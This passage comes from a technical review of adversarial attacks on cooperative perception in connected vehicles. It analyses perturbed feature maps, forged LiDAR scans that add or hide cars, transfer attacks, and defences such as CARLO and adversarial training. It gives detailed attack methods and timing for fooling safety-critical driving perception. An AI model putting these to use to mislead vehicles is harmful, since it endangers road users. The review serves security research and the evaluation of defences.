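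Having several attackers cancels much of the protection that comes from having more vehicles. Among six vehicles, two attackers who optimised their perturbations jointly cut precision to 0.55, and three cut it to 0.35. Attackers who did not coordinate cut it to 0.64 and 0.52 respectively. Even when the share of attackers was fixed, precision rose with the number of vehicles. With coordinated attackers making up half of the group, it was 0.08 among two vehicles, 0.28 among four and 0.35 among six.

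### Training the network on attacked data

Adversarial training puts the attack into the training process. For each training example, an inner step finds the perturbation that does the most damage, and an outer step adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the damage:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, δ) ],

where L is the ordinary training loss. Tu and colleagues trained V2VNet against different numbers of coordinated attackers and tested each version with four vehicles in total:

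| Attackers in training | No attacker in test | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.523 | 0.283 | 0.121 |
| 1 | 0.901 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.753 |
| 2 | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.895 | 0.889 | 0.885 |

Adversarial training almost removed the effect of the attack and barely lowered performance on honest data, although in image classification it usually lowers ordinary accuracy. A network needs to be trained against at least as many attackers as it will face, since the score of the version trained against one attacker still fell to 0.75 against three.

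With three attackers, the victim's own map was the only honest one, yet the retrained network reached a precision of 0.885, higher than the 0.82 that the original network achieved with one honest partner. This is probably because a perturbed map still consists mostly of honest data, which the retrained network has learned to recover. An attacker who ignored the limit ε and replaced whole regions of its map would leave less to recover. The network was trained and tested on the same kind of attack under the same limit, so the results do not establish how it would cope with a larger or more selective change.

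### Fifty-six ghosts in a frame

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the attack can produce an error at a chosen place, which these precision figures do not measure. They reran the attack on the same simulated scenes they had used for false object lists. They kept the original loss and settings but used the looser bound of their own attack, which lets each feature take any value in its normal range. They also let the attacker use data it could not have had in time.

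The attack caused an average of 56.2 false boxes and 3.6 missed vehicles per frame, and average precision dropped to nearly 1%. An average OPV2V frame has about 20 labelled vehicles, so the victim probably still detected most of them. A false box appeared at the chosen place in only 21.7% of cases, and the chosen car disappeared in only 14.0%. The 21.7% overstates the attack's accuracy, because any overlap with the chosen place counted as a success. The average IoU was 0.01 over all cases, or roughly 0.05 over the successful ones, so even successful false boxes typically overlapped the chosen place only slightly.

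The small perturbation makes the message hard to tell from an honest one, but it does not hide the effect on the victim's view. Many of the false boxes lay off the road or pointed the wrong way for their lane. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person or an automatic check would easily recognise such a scene as false. Their consistency check caught only 34% to 40% of the individual errors, partly because many false boxes were too far away for it to cover, but it flagged every attacked frame because a few impossible boxes are enough to show that something is wrong. A victim that recognises the attack can fall back on its own sensors, which leaves the attacker with little gain beyond disrupting the collaboration.

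How unrealistic the scene looks depends on the test conditions. In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a method they call James' Attack, apparently after James Tu, on a V2VNet detector with OPV2V data and a fixed limit on the perturbation. Average precision fell from 0.85 to 0.23 at an IoU of 0.7, but only from 0.91 to 0.79 at 0.3. The victim still found most cars and mainly put their boxes in slightly wrong places. A generic PGD attack did more damage, cutting the same two scores to 0.04 and 0.40. The 2023 test produced many more ghosts, probably in part because it used a looser perturbation limit and a different fusion network. Even so, both consensus defences that Lin and colleagues tried rejected the attacker every time.

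Zhang and colleagues also raise the difficulty of timing. To compute the gradient for a new frame, the attacker has to run g on every vehicle's feature map for that frame, including the victim's. Some of those maps may not exist yet when the attacker has to send its own. Reusing the old perturbation reduces the computation to one step, but that step still needs current data.

This objection rules out the published method, but perhaps not the idea behind it. The reuse experiment suggests that much of the attack's effect comes from earlier frames, whose data the attacker could already have. Zhang and colleagues also found that computing their own targeted attack one frame in advance did not noticeably weaken it.

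### Attacking a network the attacker does not have

The attacks described so far rely on white-box access. Tu and colleagues also tried a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute network (a surrogate) and computes the perturbation on that. The surrogate and the victim's network have no common format for feature maps, as they would for images, where both take the same pixels as input.

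Suppose each cell of a map holds 64 numbers, one per channel. If an engineer shuffles the channels at the output of f and reverses the shuffle at the input of g, the detector produces exactly the same boxes. But a perturbation computed for the shuffled version puts most of its changes in the wrong channels of the original. Two training runs with the same architecture, data and schedule can differ in this way, and in less orderly ways, because they start from different random values.

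The experiment confirmed this. An attack using a surrogate with the victim's architecture and training data lowered average precision for two vehicles only from 0.82 to 0.81. Tu and colleagues then assumed that the attacker could intercept feature maps from the victim's network but would not have the laser scans behind them, so it could not train the surrogate to reproduce the maps one by one. They instead used domain adaptation, a technique for making data from two sources statistically alike. Another network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish intercepted maps from the surrogate's, while the surrogate learns both to detect objects and to make its maps indistinguishable from the intercepted ones.

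This lowered precision to 0.72 for vehicles, and from 0.66 to 0.43 on the tabletop. Adding a technique from research on image attacks lowered tabletop precision further, to 0.36, but improved the vehicle attack by less than 0.01. Another technique, which randomly resizes the input, weakened both attacks because resizing a feature map distorts the positions of objects. All of these results are far above the 0.08 that the attacker achieved with full access to V2VNet, and an outsider who did not know the victim's architecture or training data would be at a greater disadvantage.

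Later work made transfer more effective under some conditions. Lin and colleagues combined two backbones, the networks that turn laser points into features, with three fusion methods to make six detectors. They used a different attack, which places its errors where the victim has little evidence of its own. Perturbations computed on one detector transferred poorly to the others, particularly across backbones. Optimising a single perturbation for five detectors worked better on the sixth. For V2VNet fusion with a PointPillar backbone, this reduced precision at an IoU of 0.7 from 0.85 to 0.54, while an attacker with full access reduced it to 0.42.

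The attack still worked better when the surrogates resembled the victim. With a consensus defence running, attacks built on three surrogates that all had a different backbone from the victim's reduced precision by an average of 0.27, while those built on three surrogates with a mixture of backbones reduced it by 0.34. Lin and colleagues limit their claim to detectors that exchange features in compatible formats. If the detectors' channels have unrelated meanings, it is not obvious why one perturbation should work on several of them. The only explanation offered is the general one that the perturbation captures properties the detectors share.

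Vehicles that use different networks have to translate their feature maps into a common form before they can cooperate, and this may remove the obstacle that the 2021 transfer attack faced. HEAL is one system that does this translation. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, trained an attack on one of HEAL's backbones to shift the detected position of a car. The attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against a victim with a different backbone and in 73.3% against a victim with the same one. They attribute its success across backbones to the fact that it imitates a car that has really moved, which the alignment preserves. The test covers only one pair of backbones, but it suggests that using different networks would give manufacturers little protection once their cars can exchange feature maps.

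## Forged laser scans that add or hide a vehicle

Early fusion has no such translation problem, because a laser point is a position in space and has the same meaning for every detector. An attacker can therefore add a ghost to a shared point cloud without knowing anything about the victim's network. Zhang and colleagues designed an early-fusion attack with forged scans meant to pass a receiver's physical checks. In the version of their paper published at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2024, the attack added a ghost in 86.0% of simulated cases and hid a real car in 87.3%.

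### What a real scan contains

A rotating LiDAR fires its lasers at fixed vertical angles and in regular steps as it turns, so every honest point lies on one of a known set of rays. Each ray returns one point, from the first solid surface it meets, and the space behind that surface stays empty. The rays spread out as they travel, so distant objects receive fewer of them. For a flat surface of length L and height H that faces the sensor at distance d, the number of returns is roughly

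n ≈ (L / dα) · (H / dβ),

where α and β are the horizontal and vertical angles between neighbouring rays, in radians.

The simulated sensor in OPV2V has 64 lasers covering a vertical angle of 30° and produces 1.3 million points a second. If it turns 20 times a second, the rate at which Xu and colleagues stream its data, neighbouring rays are about 0.35° apart horizontally and 0.48° vertically. If the side of a car is approximated as a rectangle 4 m long and 1.5 m high, it receives about 43 columns of 12 points at 15 m, or 516 returns. At 45 m, three times as far away, it receives about 14 columns of 4 points, or 56 returns, roughly a ninth as many.

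By the same calculation, a forged car 45 m from the attacker's sensor can have only about 56 points on its near side, because a denser one would not match the sensor's resolution.

### Building a ghost

The attacker places a 3D computer model of a car at the chosen spot and adjusts its size and heading. The attacker then calculates where each ray from its own latest scan would cross the model's surface, a technique called ray casting. A real laser would stop at the first crossing, but Zhang and colleagues keep every crossing, so a ray that enters through the near door and leaves through the far one gives two candidate points.

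The attacker then selects one candidate for each ray and replaces the ray's real return with it. This keeps one return per ray and gives the ghost a shadow, because the returns from the road behind it disappear.

With probability p, the attacker picks a candidate at random, favouring those close to the benign vehicles' sensors. Otherwise it picks the nearest candidate, which is where a real laser would stop. At p = 0, the ghost looks like a solid body seen from one side. At higher values, some rays seem to pass through the near door and return from the far one, while their neighbours stop at the near door. A solid car could not produce this pattern, although each ray is possible by itself.

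The attacker accepts this flaw because it makes the detector more likely to respond to the ghost. A denser cluster puts more points in each of the detector's cells, which strengthens the response. One sensor sees only the sides of a car that face it, but a merged cloud can show a real car from several directions. Adding points on the ghost's far side makes it more closely resemble a car in a merged cloud.

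The benign vehicles' rays pass through the ghost's position and hit the road or whatever lies beyond. This is evidence that the space is empty, but simple early fusion does not preserve it, because the detector receives only the points where the rays ended.

### Covering a real car

To hide a car, the attacker could trace its own laser rays as if the car were absent and replace the returns from the car with points on the ground. This succeeded in only 5.3% of cases. As with object lists, the attacker cannot delete what other vehicles report, so their scans still contain the car.

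Zhang and colleagues therefore hide a car by adding points around it that imitate the laser returns of an invented object. The object is shaped so that the detector does not recognise the combined cluster as a vehicle, and it is slightly larger than the car so that it also covers the edges.

A genetic algorithm finds the shape before the attack begins. It starts with a box-shaped mesh and makes a set of variants by moving the corners of its triangles at random. It tries each variant in 50 removal cases, scores the results, and forms the next generation from the variants that scored best. The score for each case is

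F = Σ IoU(y, yₜ) · log(1 − s),

summed over the boxes y that the detector reports, where yₜ is the real car's box and s is the confidence score of y. F is never positive, and it reaches zero only when no box with any confidence overlaps the car. With natural logarithms, a box with an IoU of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.9 contributes −1.84, while the same box with a confidence of 0.1 contributes −0.08. (The paper's pseudocode prints a different logarithm, but this version matches the stated aim.)

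The search uses only the detector's output, so the attacker must be able to run the model but does not need its parameters. It produces a single shape that the attacker can rescale for any target. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they kept the 50 cases out of the later test, but even if all 50 were among the 300 test cases and all succeeded, the success rate on the other 250 would still be about 85%.

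They also tested versions of the attack with parts missing. In two of these, the attacker ignored the limits of its sensor and traced rays from a point only 5 m from the target, or from several points around it. The success rates were:

| Version of the attack | Ghost added | Car hidden, no special shape | Car hidden, special shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ray casting | 70.3% | 5.3% | 6.7% |
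| Denser points, from 5 m away | 81.7% | 6.3% | 21.7% |
| Denser points, from several sides | 87.3% | 9.7% | 62.3% |
| One sampled point per ray | 83.7% | – | 86.7% |
| The same, prepared one frame ahead | 86.0% | – | 87.3% |

Ordinary ray casting is enough to create most ghosts, and greater density and coverage improve the results. Hiding a car depends far more on combining the shape with full coverage, since either achieves almost nothing without the other, and covering only the side facing the attacker is not enough. Sampling also beats the dense version from several sides by 24 percentage points, although it uses no extra rays. This is probably because it places more points near the benign sensors, where the honest returns from the car are concentrated.

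For removal, the paper's text attributes 17% to the shape alone, while this table gives 6.7%. The table is probably more reliable, because the code that Zhang and colleagues released is set up to reproduce it.

### Preparing the forgery one frame ahead

Tracing the rays took 54 milliseconds on average on an in-vehicle computer's processor, and sampling took less than 3. Together, these steps fit within the 100-millisecond sensor cycle, but an attacker that waited for its new scan before starting them would send its message noticeably late. Zhang and colleagues avoid this delay by doing the computation one frame early.

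During frame i − 1, the attacker locates the target, using a preset path for a ghost and a simple detector for a real car. It builds the forgery on its scan from that frame and records the false points and the angles of the rays it changed. When the scan for frame i arrives, it deletes the returns at those angles, moves the recorded points to the target's new position and adds them to the scan. This last step takes less than a millisecond.

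The attacker needs no data from the other vehicles for frame i. Sampling uses the positions of their sensors, which the vehicles already broadcast, and the attacker can project those positions forward from the vehicles' speeds. Starting early did not weaken the attack. The success rates in the last row of the table are slightly higher, but the difference is seven more ghosts and two more hidden cars in 300 cases each, which could be chance.

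Moving the points may leave traces, though. Zhang and colleagues argue that the forged scan remains physically valid because so little changes in 100 milliseconds. But a ghost crossing the attacker's view at 50 km/h moves 1.4 m in that time. At 15 m away, this is about 15 of the 43 columns of rays that hit the car's side. The moved points would no longer line up with the deleted returns, leaving a gap on one side of the ghost and some rays with two returns on the other. An attacker could correct this with more computation. None of the defences in the paper checks points against the sensor's pattern of rays, so the experiments do not show how much this misalignment matters.

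### The benchmark and what counts as success

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, Adv-OPV2V, by selecting scenes from OPV2V and assigning an attacker, a victim and a target in each. Each case has ten consecutive frames, or one second of driving. The published paper gives the benchmark's size as 211 scenarios in the introduction, but as 300 for spoofing and 300 for removal in the evaluation. The two success rates fit the larger figure, since they correspond to 258 and 262 cases out of 300, and no whole number of cases out of 211 rounds to either percentage.

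As in the rerun of Tu and colleagues' attack, the test for a ghost is lenient, because a box that overlaps only a corner of the chosen place counts as a success. The average IoU was 0.55 over all cases, or about 0.64 over the successful ones. Both averages fall between the usual accuracy thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. Most ghosts were probably close to the intended position, but the 86.0% success rate would be lower under either threshold.

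The ghosts' average confidence score in early fusion was 0.38, compared with 0.99 for a false box in late fusion. Real cars in the same early-fusion system did not score much higher than the ghosts. Their boxes averaged 0.45 when the attacker tried to hide them without the special shape and nearly always failed. A victim that ignored low-scoring boxes to avoid ghosts would therefore lose many real cars as well.

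Removal again requires that no box overlap the real car. Both attacks lowered average precision outside the target area by only 0.4% to 0.5%.

Success depended on how close each vehicle was to the target:

| Attacker's distance | Nearest benign vehicle's distance | Ghost added | Car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | Under 10 m | 78.8% | 93.3% |
| Under 10 m | 10 m or more | 97.0% | 98.3% |
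| 10 m or more | Under 10 m | 70.2% | 66.7% |
| 10 m or more | 10 m or more | 87.1% | 87.6% |

This is expected from the ray count, since a nearby attacker controls more rays that cross the target and a nearby benign vehicle contributes more genuine points. Counting the points directly gives a similar result. Both attacks succeeded in over 96% of cases when the attacker had at least 200 points on the target and the benign vehicles had fewer than 500, but in only about 63% when the attacker had fewer than 200 and the benign vehicles had at least 500. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many cases fall in each group, and their released code does not include this analysis.

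Pedestrians were easier to hide than cars. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to pedestrians' few laser points and low confidence scores. A second attacker raised the success rate by about 5%. Small errors in the vehicles' positions and delays of one frame made little difference. Losing 10% of all messages lowered the success rate by 10% to 20%, partly because some of the lost messages were the attacker's.

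### Why physical checks lose their force

Researchers had already developed physical checks against a different attack, in which someone fires a laser into a car's LiDAR to create false points. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) could reliably inject at most 200 points, within a horizontal angle of 10°. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across roughly 15°. Yet around 60 false points were enough to make a nonexistent vehicle appear in about 80% of attempts on three detectors.

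To find out why, the researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones and moved each car's points to a clear spot 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor. A real car there would have returned many more points, but all three detectors still reported every car, nearly always with almost the same confidence. The detectors had learned that a few points can represent a car, but not that a car returns so few only when it is partly hidden or distant.

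Their defence, CARLO, checks whether detected objects block laser rays as real vehicles would. For each detected box, it measures the free space inside, meaning the volume that laser rays have crossed. A solid car stops the rays at its surface, so a box with a lot of free space is suspicious. CARLO also checks where rays pointing towards the box were reflected, since reflections from behind it suggest that nothing solid is in the way. It cut the average success rate of laser spoofing to 5.5%.

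Zhang and colleagues tested CARLO against forged scans. They assumed that the victim applies it to each received cloud separately, because a merged cloud has no single viewpoint from which to trace rays. CARLO detected 77.7% of the forgeries made by sampling, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Following the rule of one return per ray therefore doesn't make these forgeries fully realistic, because the rays that seem to pass through the near side of the fake vehicle leave free space inside its box.

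The attacker can respond by lowering p so that fewer points penetrate the surface. When fewer than 30% of the points could penetrate it, CARLO's true positive rate fell to 63.8% and its false positive rate rose to 14.7%, while the attack's success rate dropped by only 5.6%. When none could, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still added a ghost in 70.3% of cases.

The weaker attack, the solid version, is therefore the greater threat to a victim that uses CARLO. By a rough calculation, the sampled version produces an undetected ghost in about 19% of attempts (86.0% × 22.3%). The solid version does so in about two thirds of attempts if CARLO performs no better than chance and flags about 4% of everything.

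CARLO tests whether a real scene could have produced the scan. Scans forged with a laser spoofer fail this test because the equipment can fill in only part of a car's outline. An attacker who edits the data can fill in every ray that would hit the fake car and delete every return behind it, producing the scan the sensor would have recorded if the car had been there. Testing the physics of that scan alone therefore cannot reveal that the car is fake.

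Unlike adding a car, hiding one usually requires the attacker to break the physical rules of laser scanning. With ordinary ray casting, which leaves a solid surface, the special shape hid only 6.7% of cars. CARLO cannot catch a successful removal, because it starts from detected boxes and the removal leaves no box to examine. Checking the points themselves for impossible patterns might push the attacker's success rate back towards 6.7%, but Zhang and colleagues did not test such a check.

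They did test part of LIFE, a 2021 defence by Jinshan Liu and Jung-Min Park that compares objects in LiDAR data with objects in camera images. The victim can check a received scan against images from its own camera, which the attacker does not control. This check detected about 80% of the forgeries but also flagged about 26% of normal cases, often because the camera or the LiDAR detected a distant object inaccurately. The camera, like the victim's own occupancy map, cannot confirm or rule out a car behind a truck.

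## Altered feature maps that add or hide one chosen object

A forged laser scan is much less effective in intermediate fusion, because the victim receives only the feature map that the attacker's vehicle computes from the scan. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, which starts from a forged scan and then adjusts the feature map. On Adv-OPV2V, the simulated benchmark they also used to test forged scans, this attack added a ghost at the chosen place in 90.0% of cases and hid the chosen car in 99.3%. The attacker must know the parameters of the victim's network, so the threat depends on who can obtain them.

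### Why forged points are not enough

Zhang and colleagues call intermediate fusion immune to forged scans. This is nearly true for hiding objects, but less so for adding them. Dense points from several sides, in the shape optimised for hiding cars, hid 62.3% of cars in early fusion but only 9.7% in intermediate fusion. Dense points still added a ghost in 42.7% of cases in intermediate fusion, down from 87.3% in early fusion, and ordinary ray casting added one in 36.3%. The ghosts that appeared were often poorly aligned with the chosen spot, with an average IoU of about 0.4.

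The drop comes from the stage at which the data merge. In early fusion, a benign vehicle's clear view of empty road leaves little trace in the combined point cloud. In intermediate fusion, each benign vehicle has already turned that view into features, which the victim weighs against the attacker's. In a 2026 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues found that the strength of the features in a cell grows roughly in proportion to the number of laser points there. A forged car with a normal number of points therefore produces features about as strong as a real car's, and the maps from several benign vehicles can outweigh it. Later normalisation layers, which rescale features to the range seen in training, remove part of the remaining effect. The follow-up studied attempts to move a car, where the benign vehicles' maps show the car in its true place, but their maps also counteract attempts to add or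 hide one.

Hiding a car this way is probably harder than adding one because of what the detector learned in training. Suppose the victim averages three maps, and one feature is 1 where a vehicle sees a car and 0 where it sees empty road. A ghost in the attacker's map raises the average from 0 to 0.33, and a deletion lowers it from 1 to 0.67. The two changes are the same size. But the training scenes include many cars that only one vehicle can see, so the detector has learned to accept fairly weak evidence of a car. That helps the ghost and defeats the deletion. (The detector in these tests uses attention weights instead of a plain average, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

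### A starting point, a mask and one gradient step

Before the attack, the attacker prepares a dense cluster of points, in the shape of a car for spoofing or in the special shape for removal. In each frame, it inserts the cluster into its own scan and runs the first part of the network, f, on the result. No other vehicle receives this scan, so the points don't have to follow the sensor's rays or leave believable shadows.

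In the notation used earlier, A is the attacker's honest scan and f(A) + δ is the message it sends. If A′ is the scan with the extra points, the perturbation amounts to

δ = M · ( f(A′) − f(A) + d ).

The attack starts from the difference f(A′) − f(A), which is the change in features that the extra points cause. Gradient steps produce the adjustment d. The mask M is 1 for cells around the target and 0 everywhere else, so the rest of the message is unaltered.

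The mask works because each cell describes a known patch of ground. If it is unclear which cells describe which patch in some network, the attacker can compare the maps computed with and without the extra points and see which cells changed. A more common way to confine an attack is to penalize errors elsewhere, but Zhang and colleagues point out that a penalty takes several steps to take effect, whereas a mask applies immediately.

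Zhang and colleagues explain in their conference slides that several optimisation steps would barely fit in one LiDAR cycle. The attacker therefore takes one step per frame and carries the adjustment forward, as in the 2021 attack. The shift H now follows the target's movement instead of the attacker's. If the target's centre moves from cell (x₀, y₀) to cell (x₁, y₁), H moves the number at (i, j) to (i − x₀ + x₁, j − y₀ + y₁). A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m between frames, or three to four cells if each is 0.4 m wide. Rounding to whole cells leaves an error of up to 0.2 m in each direction. As with the forged scans, the attacker does this work one frame ahead.

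After each step, the attacker clips the features to the range measured on scenes without an attack. This limit is much looser than the fixed limit of 0.1 in the 2021 attack. Zhang and colleagues see no need for a tighter limit, because individual feature values have no readable spatial meaning that a check could test. This reasoning fails if a receiver compares one vehicle's features with another's.

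### The objective on three boxes

The loss uses the same sum that scored the shapes for hiding cars in early fusion. Let z be a box that the detector proposes, σ its confidence score and zₜ the target region. Then

S = Σ IoU(z, zₜ) · log(1 − σ).

The attacker minimises S to spoof an object and −S to remove one. Each term of S is zero or negative and falls without limit as σ approaches 1, so minimising S raises the scores of boxes that overlap the target, and minimising −S lowers them.

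In an invented example, the detector proposes three boxes. A and B overlap the target, and C surrounds a real car in the next lane. The slope of S with respect to σ is −IoU / (1 − σ).

| Box | IoU with target | Confidence σ | Term in S | Slope | Spoofing | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.73 | −2.0 | Raises σ strongly | Lowers σ strongly |
| B | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.09 | −0.5 | Raises σ weakly | Lowers σ weakly |
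| C | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | No push | No push |

S starts at −0.82. If a spoofing attack raised A's score to 0.90 and B's to 0.30, S would fall to −1.98. If a removal attack lowered both scores to 0.05, −S would fall from 0.82 to 0.06. A has four times the slope of B, so the attack concentrates on A, the box that fits the target best. In spoofing, that is also the best box to have survive non-maximum suppression.

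Box C has no effect on the loss, whatever its confidence score. The objective gives the attacker no reason to disturb other cars, but only the mask protects them.

### Accuracy at the target and damage around it

As in the early-fusion tests, a spoof counts as successful if the ghost overlaps the chosen place at all. The ghosts had an average IoU of 0.46 over all cases, or 0.51 over the successful ones. For a box 4 m long and 2 m wide, 0.51 corresponds to an error of about 1.3 m along the road or 0.65 m sideways. That is accurate enough to block a lane, but the ghosts from forged scans were more accurate, with an average IoU of about 0.64. The detector gave the feature attack's ghosts much higher confidence scores, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.38 for the ghosts from forged scans. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the looser constraints on features.

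They also conclude that the vehicles' positions matter little in intermediate fusion, unlike in early fusion, but the results support this only for removal, which succeeded in 97.9% to 100% of cases at all distances. Spoofing succeeded in 97.0% of cases when the attacker was within 10 m of the target and every benign vehicle was further away, but in only 79.8% when the positions were reversed. A nearby benign vehicle therefore still gives some protection against spoofed objects.

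Average precision outside the target area fell by 2.0 percentage points for spoofing and 3.9 for removal, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for forged scans in early fusion and more than 60 for the untargeted attack on features. The mask limits which cells the attacker changes, but the effect spreads further because the victim's convolution layers combine each cell with its neighbours after fusion. A layer with a window of three by three cells spreads a change by one cell, so ten such layers would spread it by ten cells, or 4 m if each cell is 0.4 m wide.

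This spreading can't fully explain the damage, though Zhang and colleagues give it as the cause. Points forged without a gradient step go through the same layers, yet they lower detection performance on the rest of the scene by at most 0.15 points. The gradient step probably does more damage because it can produce combinations of features that no real scene would, and the network wasn't trained to contain their effects.

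### What each part contributes

According to the text of the paper, limiting the attack to a single gradient step per frame cost 63 percentage points of success for spoofing and 48 for removal. The starting point then regained 53 and 8. The paper's appendix lists the success rates behind the comparison, and they differ from the text:

| Version of the attack | Ghost added | Car hidden |
|---|---|---|
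| Many gradient steps, no starting point | 60.3% | 78.7% |
| One step, no starting point | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| One step with a starting point | 74.7% | 55.0% |
| The same, prepared one frame ahead | 68.0% | 57.7% |
| The same, with the adjustment carried forward (full attack) | 90.0% | 93.0% |
| Full attack without the starting point | 56.7% | 54.0% |

By these figures, the single step lowered the results by 39 and 21 points. The starting point then raised the spoofing result by 54 points, which matches the text, but lowered the removal result by 2.

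The removal figures are less reliable. Adding the text's 48 points to the table's 57.3% would give the many-step attack a success rate above 100%. The table also gives 93.0% for the full removal attack, while the main results give 99.3%, even though Zhang and colleagues describe those results as a subset of this table in the guide to their released code. The table lists the same average IoU, 0.81, for every removal test in intermediate fusion. If 93% of the cars had disappeared, 93% of the IoUs would be zero and the average could not exceed 0.07, so that column must contain an error. The success rates by distance are all between 97.9% and 100%, so their average could be 99.3% but not 93.0%.

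In both versions, a single spoofing step from nothing achieves little, but starting from forged points makes up most of the shortfall. The objective may explain why. Detectors usually compute a score from a raw output x as σ = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so the slope of a term in S with respect to x is −IoU · σ. On an empty patch of road σ is close to zero, so the gradient almost vanishes. For a box with an IoU of 0.8, the slope is only −0.008 at a score of 0.01 but −0.48 at a score of 0.60, sixty times as steep. The forged points raise the score enough for a step to have an effect. Removal starts from a real car with a high score, where the gradient is already strong, which may be why a single step did better there.

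Carrying the adjustment forward raised the spoofing success rate from 68.0% to 90.0%, but it also doubled the loss of average precision outside the target area, from 1.0 to 2.0 points. For removal, neither the starting point nor carrying the adjustment forward helped by itself, but together they raised the success rate by more than 35 points. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this result, and it is risky to build on because of the doubts about the removal figures.

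The paper describes the many-step version as the practical upper bound for the attack, because it has no time limit and can use data from the current frame. In the table, the full attack beats it at both adding and hiding objects. The many-step version lacks the full attack's starting point and uses a penalty instead of the mask, so its results show what extra computation achieves without those two advantages.

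### A tight time budget

The attack took an average of 89 milliseconds per frame on an in-vehicle computer with a graphics processor. The gradient step took 67 milliseconds of that, and inserting the prepared points took less than 1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack fits within the 100-millisecond LiDAR cycle.

However, by their own formula, the attacker has less than a full cycle. It needs the other vehicles' feature maps before it can compute the gradient, and its own message then takes time to arrive. If T is the cycle length and t the transmission delay, the computation has to finish within T − 2t. With the 5-millisecond delay that Xu and colleagues calculated for a compressed feature map, the attacker has 90 milliseconds, so the average attack, which takes 89, barely fits. With the 10 milliseconds that Zhang and colleagues report for sending a much simpler map of the road,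 the attacker has 80, which is enough for the gradient step but not for the whole attack.

Newer hardware has not clearly solved the problem. When Zhang and colleagues reran the one-step method in 2026 as a baseline for shifting cars, it took about 70 milliseconds on a server-class graphics processor. They note that some systems run at 20 cycles a second, which leaves the attacker at most 50 milliseconds per cycle. An attacker that ran out of time could probably reuse the previous adjustment, moved to the target's new position, but its effect would weaken if this happened often.

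Lost messages can also hurt the feature attack in a way that doesn't apply to forged scans. If a benign vehicle's map doesn't reach the attacker, the attacker computes its gradient from an incomplete set. Still, when 10% of all messages were lost, success fell within the same range as for forged scans and stayed at 60% or more. Zhang and colleagues treat 10% message loss as the worst a usable network would have. A second attacker raised the feature attack's success by only about 2%, probably because one attacker left little room for improvement.

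### Other detectors, pedestrians and cyclists

The main results come from a detector with a PointPillar backbone and attention-based fusion. The attack succeeded about as often when Zhang and colleagues replaced the backbone with VoxelNet, or the fusion network with V2VNet or CoBEVT, which merges the maps with a transformer. In each test, the attacker knew the new network's parameters, so the results show that all of these designs are vulnerable, but not that a perturbation made for one would work on another.

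FPV-RCNN was the only detector that made removal hard. Its second stage fuses boxes proposed by different vehicles, much as late fusion does. A benign vehicle that sees the car can still propose a box for it, and the attacker cannot delete that box by changing its own features. The second stage is also non-differentiable, so the attacker cannot use gradients to compute directly how to change its outcome.

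Zhang and colleagues report this difficulty only for removal. That fits the pattern in late fusion, where a box from an honest vehicle restores a deleted car, but a fake car remains even when no honest vehicle reports it. The result also suggests a simple safeguard they did not test, in which the victim runs the detector on its own features as well as on the merged ones and keeps the boxes from both. The victim would then keep any car it could detect alone, even if the shared features were attacked, but it would also keep false detections that fusion might have corrected. An attacker could still hide cars that only other vehicles can see.

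OPV2V contains only vehicles, so the researchers added pedestrians and cyclists to the simulation and retrained the detectors. The attacks generally worked on both. Pedestrians were again the easiest to remove, and in intermediate fusion, cell size may be part of the reason. If cells are 0.4 m wide, a car measuring 4 m by 2 m covers about 50 of them, while a pedestrian covers only a few, so the attacker has less evidence from honest vehicles to overcome.

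There is less evidence for these comparisons than for the main results. The paper shows them only as bars in a chart, and Zhang and colleagues say that the released code doesn't include them. Other researchers would have to rebuild the pedestrian and cyclist scenes to check the comparisons.

### Who has the victim's network

Zhang and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access because every participant carries the model. But a participant needs only f to send feature maps and its own g to use the maps it receives, so it has white-box access to the victim only if the victim uses the same g.

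Cars are most likely to share a neural network within one manufacturer's fleet, if they all run the same version of the software. Extracting the parameters from one car would then expose the others until an update changed the network. Cars from different manufacturers would share a network only if a standard required it or they bought it from the same supplier. Either would make collaboration easier but also give an attacker more potential victims.

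At the other extreme, two manufacturers might train their networks separately and agree on no common format. Their cars would then be safe from each other's altered features, but only because they couldn't use any features from each other.

The harder case lies in between, where manufacturers keep their own networks but translate the features into a shared space. An attacker might then know the shared space and its own g but not the victim's. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 threat model, such an attacker optimises the perturbation on its own network and relies on it transferring to the victim's. This worked for the one pair of backbones they tested, but that test involved moving cars and used a different method. The figures of 90.0% and 99.3% come from an attacker with the victim's exact network, so they would probably be lower in a mixed fleet. The follow-up also covers only academic, open-source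 detectors, and it notes that industry systems may have undisclosed defences.

An attacker who owns a car may also be unable to read its network's parameters because the manufacturer has locked them away, but still be able to run the network and see the resulting boxes. The attacker could then estimate the gradient by changing one number in the feature map at a time, slightly up and slightly down. With 64 numbers in each of the 50 cells that a car covers, one step would take 6,400 runs of the network, far too many for a tenth of a second. The attacker could instead record feature maps and the boxes they produce, and use them to train a copy of g in advance. Unlike the attacker in the 2021 transfer test, this one would have matching inputs and outputs to learn from, but Zhang and colleagues did not test how well such a copy would work.

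An attacker who can't do any of this can still insert forged points and run them through f, which every sender must be able to run. In the simulated tests, this added a ghost in 36% to 43% of cases and hid a car in fewer than 10%. Keeping the parameters secret would therefore prevent most removals but only about half of the ghosts.

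## Tests with recordings from real cars, and a cross-check of free and occupied space

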